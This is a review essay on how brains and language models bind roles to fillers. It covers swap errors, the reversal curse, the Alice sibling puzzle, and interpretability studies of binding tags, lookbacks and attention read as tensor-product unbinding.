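Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, looked for the cause of swaps in neural recordings from monkeys that had to remember two colours and report one. They concluded that swaps happen when the animal remembers both colours correctly but selects the wrong one from memory. A pointer to the wrong address would produce this error, but so would reading a tensor product with the wrong role vector, so the finding does not favour either theory.

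The same ambiguity affects *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, which explains swaps with a population of model neurons, each tuned to a certain colour at a certain place. This is a conjunctive code, but if a neuron's response is the product of its tuning to the colour and its tuning to the place, it is also one entry of a tensor product. In that model, colour and tilt are linked only through their shared place. *Location-independent feature binding in visual working memory for sequentially presented objects* removed place as a cue by showing items one after another in the same spot. With short gaps between items, the share of swaps rose from 12 to 25 per cent, but people still reported the right item 67 per cent of the time. Place matters a great deal, but people can bind without it, as they must when they bind John to the role of lover.

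### About four variables

People also have a separate limit on how many variables they can relate at once. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, a fertiliser might help more in wet soil than in dry, but how much more might depend on the crop, and the crop's influence might depend on the season. People can't work out such an interaction by considering only two variables at a time. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance.

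Halford, Wilson and Phillips had already proposed a reason for the limit of four variables in 1998, using tensor products that multiply a vector for the relation by one vector for each variable. With ten numbers in each vector, a relation between four variables needs 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 units, and one between five needs a million. LISA has a similar limit because its time slots are limited. But a code that adds up separate role-filler products, as Smolensky's usually does, grows much more slowly. The limit of four therefore supports at most one version of the multiplication view, and it fits synchrony about as well. Chance performance also shows only that people lost track of the structure, not that they paired a role with the wrong filler.

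People can get around the limit by combining variables into one. For example, a driver can think about speed instead of tracking distance and time separately, but has to separate them again to work out how changing one would affect the other.

### Who bit whom

In Fernanda Ferreira's 2003 study, the best-known demonstration of role errors in simple sentences, people heard a sentence and then named either who did the action or who it was done to. They did well on "the man bit the dog", even though the event is unlikely, but got the roles wrong roughly a quarter of the time on "the dog was bitten by the man". Ferreira argues that listeners often rely on two shortcuts, assuming that the first noun is the doer and that the sentence describes something likely. In the second sentence, both shortcuts make the dog the biter. People had little trouble with "it was the man who bit the dog", which also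 uses rare grammar, so rarity alone doesn't explain the errors.

Markus Bader and Michael Meng questioned in 2018 whether listeners misunderstand such sentences. People rarely made errors when asked to judge whether a sentence was plausible, which would be strange if they had understood that the dog did the biting. The mistakes may instead arise when people try to recall who did the action, much as the monkeys remembered both colours but selected the wrong one.

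Sentences are also harder to understand when their participants are similar, as they would be if the brain used Plate's vectors. Gordon, Hendrick and Johnson showed in 2001 that people struggle more with "the barber that the lawyer admired" than with "the barber that Joe admired".

A network that cannot bind at all relies on expectation far more than people do. Holyoak and Hummel describe the Story Gestalt model, which Mark St. John trained on a million short texts about people driving to places such as restaurants and beaches. Given a text in which George decided to go to the airport, the model typically output that he drove to the restaurant or the beach. Ferreira's listeners sometimes followed expectation too, but they understood most of the implausible sentences correctly.

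### What each theory predicts

These errors suggest four conditions under which misbinding should become more common. The three views give different reasons for them.

| Condition | Timing | Multiplication | Connections and pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More bindings at once | Sudden failure when the time slots run out | Gradual decline as crosstalk builds up | Sudden failure when free places run out, or gradual decline in a coarse conjunctive code |
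| More similar items | No effect, unless the cue is also imprecise | More crosstalk between similar roles | More errors if units respond to a range of features or addresses are alike |
| Less time | Groups have not yet separated in time | Noisy neurons have less time to average out | Items bound together before attention has separated them |
| Another pairing is more familiar | No effect without long-term memory | No effect without long-term memory | Old connections compete with new ones |

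The steady rise in swaps is weak evidence for gradual decline. Someone who can hold four items on some trials and five on others will produce a smooth curve on average, even if each failure is sudden.

Similarity is a better test, because timing alone doesn't explain why bars at 40 and 50 degrees should be easier to confuse than bars at 40 and 130, while overlapping role vectors do. Still, an imprecise memory for the cue would have the same effect in LISA. Ivry and Prinzmetal also found that people exchange similar colours more often than dissimilar ones, even when they identify the colours almost perfectly. Treisman had found no effect of similarity, but those experiments tested whether colours moved more often between objects of the same shape or size.

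Blended answers might help distinguish the theories. Simple crosstalk mixes the right tilt with the wrong one, so answers should fall between the two, while a pointer to the wrong place retrieves the wrong tilt intact. In swap errors, answers cluster around the other items' tilts, which looks more like a pointer. But a tensor product could produce the same pattern if each tilt had its own neurons and the readout selected the most active group.

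We can't use time pressure and familiarity to choose between the theories, because each theory can explain both with small additions. The evidence on familiarity is also mixed. Ivry and Prinzmetal cite experiments in which colours were less likely to move between letters in different syllables, so knowledge of language affects which features people exchange. But Treisman reported in 1986 that when people expected an orange carrot and saw one in the wrong colour, they did not mistakenly see it in the orange of another object.

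Researchers can test a language model on all four conditions without knowing how it binds. A model with fallible bindings should make more errors as items are added or become more alike. A model with no bindings should do badly even with two items whenever the familiar pairing is wrong, as the Story Gestalt model did with George.

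## The view that language models do not bind properly

The Story Gestalt model's errors show how badly a network can do without bindings. Some researchers think that neural networks in general have a milder form of the same weakness. Greff and colleagues made the broadest case for this in December 2020, before any of today's leading language models existed. They think that the fixed routing of information in standard networks is why these networks need so much training data and cope badly with unfamiliar situations. A network that could reuse objects and ideas as building blocks would, in their view, have to do three things:

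- Segregation: divide raw input into meaningful units, for example by working out which parts of an image belong to the apple and which to the pear.
- Representation: keep each unit's features separate from those of the others, so that the apple's red does not end up on the pear.
- Composition: relate the units to one another and use them in new inferences.

Greff and colleagues drew their evidence from the networks of the time. Image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape, and programs that had learned the video game Breakout failed when the paddle was in a slightly different place. They concluded that training alone does not teach networks to process symbols, and that their design must encourage it. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the argument needs more recent evidence.

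### The reversal curse

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case that language models do not bind properly. A model that has learned from its training data that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often cannot identify Mary Stone's husband. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023, and found that GPT-4 could identify a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

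The short description of the reversal curse, that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer "B is A", is slightly misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names does not always give a valid conclusion. If the dog chased the cat, it doesn't follow that the cat chased the dog. A fair test checks whether the model can answer both "Whom did the dog chase?" and "Who chased the cat?", since both questions are about the same fact.

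The curse concerns knowledge stored in a model's weights. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, note that language models can use information flexibly when it is in the prompt, but often fail to when they learned it in training. A model that cannot name Mary Stone's husband from memory may therefore be able to name him when the prompt mentions the marriage. How the model binds names within a prompt is a separate question.

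Wang and Sun call the reversal curse a binding failure because they use "binding" broadly. They think language models are good at perceptual binding, which joins "Mary" and "Stone" into one concept, but bad at conceptual binding, which joins everything a model has learned about Mary Stone into one body of knowledge. They attribute this weakness to two causes.

Wang and Sun call one of these inconsistency. A transformer's lower layers recognise names in the input, while its upper layers prepare names for the output. Wang and Sun conjecture that training does not make these two representations of Mary match, so what the model learns about Mary as an answer does not help when she is the subject of the question. Hummel and Holyoak had the same worry about representing Mary differently as lover and as beloved. Storing the fact as the tensor product Tom ⊗ Mary would avoid the problem, because a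 network can use either name to retrieve the other.

The other cause is entanglement, in which learning about one concept disturbs another. Suppose that the network builds the vectors for two people, *a* and *b*, from the same set of vectors *v*<sub>i</sub>, using different weights:

*a* = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub> and *b* = Σ<sub>i</sub> β<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>

Training can only change *a* by changing the shared vectors, which changes *b* as well. If *g*<sub>a</sub> and *g*<sub>b</sub> are the directions in which *a* and *b* should move to reduce the model's error, a training step of size η moves *a* by

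Δ*a* = η [(α · α) *g*<sub>a</sub> + (α · β) *g*<sub>b</sub>]

With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), the first product is 2 and the second is 1, so *a* receives one part of the change meant for *b* for every two parts of its own. This is crosstalk during learning, and it should be strongest between people with similar names.

### Removing one cause at a time

Wang and Sun first tested whether transformers could learn reversal without names. They gave every person and relation its own vector and trained models on six pairs of opposite relations. The training data included each fact in both directions for one group of people and in only one direction for another. The researchers then tested the models on the missing direction. A model scored 1 if it ranked the right answer first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on. Average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. These were the best test scores at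 any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance, but they show that the transformer's design does not rule out reversal.

The next models had to read and write people's two-part names, and ten people shared each part. Standard transformers now got 0.0 per cent of the reverse questions right, regardless of depth.

To deal with inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The model predicts the vector that its own lower layers produce when they process Mary Stone's name, rather than the tokens of the name. The vector for Mary as the answer then has to match the vector for Mary as the subject. These models answered many of the reverse questions correctly.

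They still suffered from entanglement, and the pattern fits the formula. Performance got worse as Wang and Sun added layers, and when 20 people shared each part of a name, the performance of some deeper models dropped almost to zero. Making the layers wider helped only a little. A memory layer helped much more, because it has a huge number of units but uses only a few for each name, so different names hardly overlap. It had almost the same effective number of parameters as the wide layers (61.4 million against 61.1 million), so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Memory layers did not help standard transformers, which suggests that inconsistency is the first obstacle.

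Reversal is useful in arithmetic as well as for facts about families. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model can work out that Z is 8 only if it can get from "X plus Y" back to Z. Wang and Sun's new design learned thousands of such facts and chained them over several steps more accurately than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same facts in their prompts. But those two models date from early 2025, and Wang and Sun built their design for the task.

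They acknowledge that their solution relies heavily on human help. They had to know where in the network the concepts appear, and they built the memory layer on the assumption that each name belongs to a different person. The layer would interfere if one person had two names.

### One fact or two?

A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still not have stored it as one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words, so the models practised predicting the start of a sentence from its end. On facts about fictional celebrities, accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to 45 per cent for a version of Google's Gemma 3 and reached 86 per cent for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the name at the start of the fact.

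They then compared the models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The vectors were far apart, and they found no distinctive step from one to the other using a linear probe. The models seem to have stored "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Mary's husband is Tom" as separate entries. A nonlinear link could exist, since the probe could only detect linear ones. Still, this is good evidence that a model can give better answers without having the unified knowledge that Wang and Sun have in mind.

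Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a standard model to reverse facts without changing its design or training it on the reversed facts. They taught a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 about 100 randomly matched couples. After training only on questions like "The husband of Alice is?", it got none of the reverse questions right. They then added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated the original facts six times. Accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose to about 50 per cent.

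For a simplified one-layer transformer, they can prove why this works. After training only on the original facts, the model gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. Adding the identity statements gives the right candidate a higher score. In the larger model, the statements also trained the model to produce "Alice" as an answer, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that this kind of training is necessary.

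So the reversal curse is not an unavoidable result of the transformer design. But accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent when each person's name was a one-token number to only 10 per cent when names were three tokens long. That fits Wang and Sun's view that the trouble starts when a model has to connect concepts to names.

### An argument from architecture

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues more broadly that language models are good at completing patterns but cannot reliably carry out the procedures they describe, and attributes this to the way they work. For example, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, yet could correctly explain how to compare decimals.

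Part of the argument is that each token starts with a vector that averages over all its uses. When Zhang prompted a Llama 2 model with "9.11 is a", the continuations included "tragedy" and "remembrance", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". Zhang concludes that models cannot reliably bind "9.11" to the role of a number. But nothing in the prompt indicated that 9.11 was a number. A token's first vector is also only a starting point, because later layers use attention to add information from the context.

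Zhang also argues that feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately, cannot multiply exactly and so have to memorise patterns. This may explain errors in arithmetic, but binding Tom to the role of husband only requires moving information the model already has, which attention can do. Zhang supports the argument by claiming that multiplication lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. That claim is mistaken, because multiplying whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in that class.

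Finally, Zhang argues that next-token training treats both explanations and worked examples as text to predict, so nothing connects knowing a method with using it. In Llama 2, the vectors for explanations of arithmetic and for calculations formed separate clusters. But they would probably do so even if the model did connect knowing a method with using it, because the two kinds of text use very different words.

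### Alice's brothers and sisters

Zhang's two main examples are the reversal curse and a puzzle from the paper *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024). Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. According to Zhang, solving the puzzle requires rebinding Alice from the person who has sisters to one of the sisters.

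Many leading models of the time did badly on the puzzle. Averaged over several versions, GPT-4o was right 65 per cent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43 per cent, while most others scored below 20 per cent. Accuracy also depended surprisingly on the numbers in the puzzle. GPT-4 almost always failed with four sisters and one brother, but almost always succeeded with one sister and four brothers.

Nezhurina and colleagues do not think binding is the problem. Models did well on three similar questions: how many siblings Alice has, how many girls there are in total, and how many brothers Alice's sister has. The question about girls has the same answer as the original puzzle and requires the model to work out from "she" that Alice is a girl.

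These controls show that models can bind "female" to Alice, but they don't test the change of perspective that Zhang describes. The question about Alice's sister comes closest. But Alice and her sister have the same brothers, so a model that ignored the sister and repeated Alice's number of brothers would also be right. On the original puzzle, the most common wrong answer was Alice's number of sisters, which is what such a model would output.

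Performance on the puzzle varies with the numbers, which is better evidence against Zhang, because a model with no way to rebind Alice should fail whatever the numbers are. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish failures caused by a model's architecture from uneven performance on minor variations of a task. The puzzle results look like uneven performance, though they note that architectural limits can cause that too. GPT-4 could evidently make the change of perspective, but not reliably.

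Models that reason at length before answering do better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved a harder puzzle about cousins nearly every time, but on one about overlapping circles of colleagues, its success rate ranged from below 60 per cent to above 80 per cent when only one number changed. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports that models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 clearly improved, but that their performance still fluctuated strongly.

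There seem to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026. The original puzzle would no longer test them well, because it has been public since June 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such puzzles took a small Llama model from zero to strong performance, so a high score could reflect training on the puzzle. A fair test would need a new puzzle with the same change of perspective.

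### The objection from computer-checked proofs

By late 2026, language models can write long mathematical proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot bind variables. A simple example is the proof that if *a* divides *b*, and *b* divides *c*, then *a* divides *c*. Since *a* divides *b*, *b* = *a* × *k* for some whole number *k*. Since *b* divides *c*, *c* = *b* × *m* for some whole number *m*, so *c* = *a* × *k* × *m*. A writer who confused *m* with *k* would get *c* = *a* × *k* × *k*, which is wrong when *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 2 and 6. A long proof contains thousands of such assignments, and the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong one unless the step happens to be valid anyway.

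Defenders of the view can reply that the model succeeds largely because of the checker. If a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, it has about one chance in 22,000 of writing the whole proof correctly. But if the checker tests each step and the model can try again, even a model that is right only 90 per cent of the time needs only about 11,000 attempts at individual steps to finish the proof. A finished proof therefore doesn't show that the model rarely misbinds.

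However, the checker can't make up for a model that has no bindings. If a step uses three variables and the model chooses each at random from 20, it will be right on average once in 8,000 attempts, and a proof of 10,000 steps would take about 80 million attempts. The proofs are strong evidence that models can bind variables, but weaker evidence that they do so reliably without a checker.

Some AI proofs do not go through such a checker. In June 2026, Scientific American reported on experts who met at Harvard to grade AI solutions to mathematical problems by hand. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. If the AI systems did not use a checker while they worked, success here is better evidence of unaided binding than success with a checker, though the standard allows small errors.

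Another reply is that AI systems can make many attempts and keep the best one. A model that finds a proof only 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of finding one in 300 independent attempts. But this only works if something can recognise the right answer. Nezhurina and colleagues found that taking the most common answer did not help on versions of the Alice puzzle that were hard for models, because that answer was wrong. Many attempts can explain success at proofs better than success at tasks where nobody can check the result, such as summarising who agreed to what in a long email exchange.

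Zhang replies that written steps work around the problem without solving it. A model can write down that Alice is one of her brother's sisters before it counts them. In an example from *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), the model writes a separate step for the number of sisters "from brother perspective". Relying on such steps does count against the idea that models can do everything internally. But people also use paper for long proofs, and a model has to find the right variable in its notes and use it correctly, which is itself a form of binding. Zhang's reply therefore implies that models can bind items in the text in front of them.

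Written steps help less with the reversal curse. Zhang suggests that a model could start with "Since Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and conclude that her son must be Tom Cruise. That would work if the model could recall the first fact, but that fact starts with the name the model is supposed to find. Computer-checked proofs also have little bearing on the curse, because a proof introduces its variables in the text, so the model doesn't have to recover them from its weights.

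## The view that language models bind with learned tags and pointers

The computer-checked proofs are good evidence that language models can keep track of variables within a text, but they don't show how. Since 2023, several groups have looked inside models and found versions of the same mechanism. The model gives matching internal tags to items that belong together, and later uses the tags to get from one item to the other.

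### Binding tags

This line of work began with Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave models a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that a model answers as follows:

1. It creates an abstract tag for each pair. The tag doesn't depend on who the person is or which country it is.
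2. The vectors for Alice record both Alice and tag 1, and the vectors for France record both France and tag 1. Bob and Thailand get tag 2.
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country that has Bob's tag.

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions, mostly on a version of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. One is factorizability, meaning that an item's vectors contain only the item and its tag. For example, another text might begin with Carol, who lives in the capital of Japan. Japan is the first country in that text, so it should also have tag 1. If a researcher copies Japan's vectors over those for France, the model should output that Alice lives in Tokyo and Bob still lives in Bangkok. Interventions of this kind worked as predicted. When Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the person's vectors, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person. For the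 original person, its predictions were spread roughly evenly.

The other prediction is position independence, which means that the model finds a country by its tag rather than its position in the text. LLaMA adds information about position during attention, so researchers can change where a vector appears to be without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two countries' vectors. A model that relied on position would then have put Alice in Bangkok, but the answers hardly changed. Countries in later positions got slightly higher probabilities, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a separate bias, which seems right, because an effect that is the same for Alice and Bob can't indicate who lives where.

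The tags also behave like vectors that the model adds to the items:

vector for France in pair 1 = *f*(France) + *b*(1)

If this is right, subtracting the first country's average vector from the second's should cancel out the countries and leave *b*(2) − *b*(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They then added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags and keep the countries unchanged. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

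| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing, because two swaps should cancel out and they did. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

It may seem odd that addition works here, when adding the vectors for "dogs chase cats" loses track of who did the chasing. The difference is that a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If a model added a tagged red, square, blue and circle into one vector, the total would be

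red + *b*(1) + square + *b*(1) + blue + *b*(2) + circle + *b*(2)

and a blue square beside a red circle would give exactly the same total. Tags are useful only as long as the items that carry them stay apart. Separate vectors also take care of Jackendoff's two stars, since each mention of "star" has its own.

Tags from one kind of text often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from a task with three people and three countries, then put back tags estimated from the same task, and the model was right 88 per cent of the time. With tags from sentences about people's favourite foods it was right 80 per cent of the time, and with tags from coloured shapes 71 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Mixtures of tags also worked, but when two tags were too close together the model could no longer tell the pairs apart, which is one reason to expect errors in long lists.

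Models don't always use tags. In a multiple-choice task, the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu received options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. The vectors at the end of each option encoded the letter and its answer together, without an abstract tag. This is closer to a conjunctive code, so a single model may well bind in more than one way.

### Tags that count

Feng and Steinhardt did not determine what the tags encode. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the tags largely encode the order in which items appear. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the model's vectors for the boxes. In the middle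 layers of Llama 2, these vectors lined up along one direction in order of mention.

They then moved the vector for Box Z along that direction in equal steps. After one step, the model's answer for what the box contained was the stone, and after two steps it was the map. After three steps the answer was still the map, and after four it was the string, skipping the coat. So each tag covers a stretch of a continuous line rather than being a separate label, and a vector can land in the wrong stretch.

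Adding words such as "I will find out that" to the start of the text moves every box to a later position but doesn't change their order. The direction that Dai and colleagues found closely tracked the order of the boxes and had almost no correlation with the number of added words. This finding also fits position independence, because a model can choose the tag by counting items as it reads, and a researcher who later moves the vector doesn't change the tag inside it.

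However, the order tags were nearly as clear when the text said only that the coffee and Box Z "are scattered around". The tag therefore shows that both items came first, but not that one contains the other.

### A grid of people and relations

A single tag has another limitation. Suppose that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm. If both cities have Sean's tag, the tag doesn't show which is his home town. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, published in April 2026, argue that models solve this with two coordinates, one for the person and one for the relation:

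| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Person 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They looked for these coordinates in the cities' vectors using partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions that best predict a set of numbers. At layer 15, two to five directions predicted both coordinates almost perfectly. When they plotted the vectors along the best two directions, the cities formed a rough grid.

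A model may not use everything a probe can read, so they also tested whether changing the vectors changed the model's answers. They asked questions in the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model could not find the answer by matching the wording of the text. They moved the vector for an answer such as Berlin to 10,000 points across the grid. Berlin's score was highest when the vector was in Berlin's own cell, and the score fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions made the model much less accurate, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect. When they shifted the relation coordinate of the example city in the question by one, the model favoured the answer for the next relation.

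Dai and colleagues found the grid in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B across five subject areas. But the directions fitted to one area often predicted the coordinates poorly in another. The predictions improved after the researchers shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two areas, but part of that improvement follows from the method, because they calculated a separate shift for each cell of the grid. Relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates, so the second coordinate is more than a count. All the main texts were machine-generated.

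### Lookbacks

Tags are useful only if the model can get from one to another. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole process in stories about what characters believe. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills a different one with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her container.

Prakash and colleagues call the basic step a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag. It stores one, the address, next to information that might be useful later, and sends the other, the pointer, to the place where a question comes up. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the information stored there. This makes sense for a system that reads from left to right, because it processes the story before it has access to the question.

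In Llama 3 70B, answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

1. The model gives order tags to the characters, containers and drinks (layers 20–34).
2. It copies the tags for Carla and her container to the vector for "coffee", which also has the tag "second drink" (layers 33–38).
3. The question sends copies of Carla's and the container's tags to the last token. They match the copies stored with the coffee and bring back "second drink".
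4. The last token holds "second drink" (layers 34–52), then uses it to fetch the word "coffee" (layers 52–56).

The best evidence is a wrong answer that the model gave in an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea, then copied the vector for its last token into the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", since the vector already contained the word. But when they copied it at layers 34–52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for Carla in both stories. At those layers the vector contained only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer.

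When the story says that one character can see what the other does, the model seems to use another lookback to add the second character's knowledge to the first's. The experiments used only two characters, so they couldn't determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

Prakash and colleagues also report results for Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds but don't measure how often it does. An incorrect answer could come from a lost tag, a wrong match or something else.

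### Learning to follow x = y

In most of these experiments, an item's role is clear from what kind of thing it is. Given Alice and France, Alice must be the one who lives in France. "The dog chased the cat" is harder, since either animal could be the chaser. A tag shared by the dog and the cat would show that they belong to the same event, but not which one did the chasing.

Program code offers a cleaner test, because the same letter can appear on either side of an equals sign. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer of 38 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j among irrelevant assignments, and end with a query for the value of w. To answer, the model has to follow the chain from w to j to k to 2. The chains had up to four steps.

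The model learned in three phases. At first it had learned only to answer with a number, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent, because the model had learned to answer with a number from the first or second line. That often worked, since long chains tended to start near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent on programs outside the training data.

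By then the model was carrying the number along the chain from one line to the next, with different layers handling different steps. Wu and colleagues also found separate sets of directions for numbers and for variable names. The model's answer changed as expected 92 per cent of the time when they swapped only the part of the vector that held the number, and 87 per cent of the time when they swapped only the part that held the variable name.

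The model kept its shortcut, though, and usually took the number straight from the first line when the answer was there. In four-step programs, Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway along the chain, so their explanation is incomplete for the hardest cases. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to bind variables from examples, and that a nearly perfect score can come from a mixture of real binding and a shortcut that happens to work.

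### Variables without names

A related mechanism handles patterns in which no variable has a name. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary words, such as "lamp river lamp" and "coin tiger coin", followed by "cloud spoon". The pattern is ABA, so the right answer is "cloud". The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

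Each layer of a transformer runs many attention lookups side by side, called heads. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of heads that work in turn:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, detect that the last word of an example repeats its first word, and mark it as an A.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict that the next item will be an A as well.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that is currently A, which is "cloud".

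They separated the variable from the word by comparing an ABA prompt with an ABB prompt whose examples ended in the same words. For instance, "lamp" is an A in "lamp river lamp" but a B in "river lamp lamp". Copying the output of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Disabling the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. They had to disable almost all of the heads with weak effects in the same layers to get the same result.

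The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the vectors for A still contained traces of the particular word. Yang and colleagues think these traces may explain why models, like people, reason better about some content than other content.

### Does the design matter, or the data?

Greff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that networks would not learn to process symbols unless their design encouraged it. In November 2026, Li and Webb tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. To check whether a network used abstract roles, they swapped its internal vector for A with the one for B and counted how often the answer changed to fit the other rule.

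Whether the swap worked depended on how varied the training data were. With 200 training examples it almost never worked, and with 100,000 it always did. In another test, every word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. The networks got nearly perfect scores on new examples of the same kind, but the swap had almost no effect, so they had probably learned which words were As instead of the rule. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles.

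Binding tags showed a similar pattern. The task was to read a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and answer "tall". If words could appear in any role during training, swapping the tags changed the answer every time, but if each word had a fixed role, swapping them changed it only 44 per cent of the time.

More surprisingly, a plain network with no attention also passed the swap test every time, on both tasks. It had an easier job than a language model does. It received the whole five-word sequence at once and had separate weights for each position, so it didn't have to find an item that could be anywhere in a long text. The result counts against Greff and colleagues' conclusion, but only for very small problems. Li and Webb's transformers learned the symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups, so the study reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues saw in a large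 model.

### Attention as unbinding

Attention closely resembles Smolensky's unbinding, though it may not be necessary for binding. Dhayalkar (2026) suggests in *Attention as Binding* that queries and keys act as roles and values as fillers, and that attention retrieves the filler whose role matches the query.

In a simplified form of attention this is exactly true. Without the softmax and the scaling, the blend that a query *q* retrieves is

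Σ<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub> (*k*<sub>j</sub> · *q*) = (Σ<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub> ⊗ *k*<sub>j</sub>) *q*

The bracket on the right is a tensor product representation with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and multiplying it by *q* is unbinding. Both claims follow from simple algebra, so they don't need experimental support.

Real transformers do use the softmax, which means the equality no longer holds, but it reduces crosstalk. Suppose cat has the key (1, 0) and dog has the key (0.6, 0.8), like the overlapping roles in the earlier example. Without the softmax, the query (1, 0) returns cat + 0.6 dog. With the softmax and a query ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 6 (ignoring the scaling), and the weights are about 0.98 for cat and 0.02 for dog. A transformer can therefore separate similar roles well if it learns to make its queries and keys long enough.

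For full-sized models, Dhayalkar's proposal is an analogy. The paper is a conceptual review with no theorem or experiments of its own, and it lists the exact conditions for equivalence as an open problem. Dhayalkar expects the analogy to work best when keys are nearly perpendicular and attention concentrates on a few tokens. When attention spreads over many tokens or one attention head does several jobs, models should confuse their variables. This is plausible but still needs testing.

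The analogy is also inexact about storage. Smolensky and Plate multiply a role by its filler to make a new vector, whereas attention keeps a key and its value separate at the same token, more like an entry in a table. The experiments on tags and lookbacks show that in certain models and tasks, changing a tag changes which item the model retrieves. This result is narrower than either the algebra or the analogy.

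### Tags and the brain

Of the brain theories, Kriete and colleagues' pointers are the closest match. In a lookback, the tag "second drink" leads to "coffee" much as the address in their patient store leads to "steak". Neither the tag nor the address depends on the word it leads to. But language models learn their tags in training, with no hand-made map of addresses.

Binding tags don't rely on timing, but they roughly fit the looser description that Hummel and Holyoak were willing to accept in place of synchrony. A tag marks what belongs together for the length of one text, and the same tag can go on any item. So the tags count against the idea that a network needs synchrony to bind, but not against the rest of LISA.

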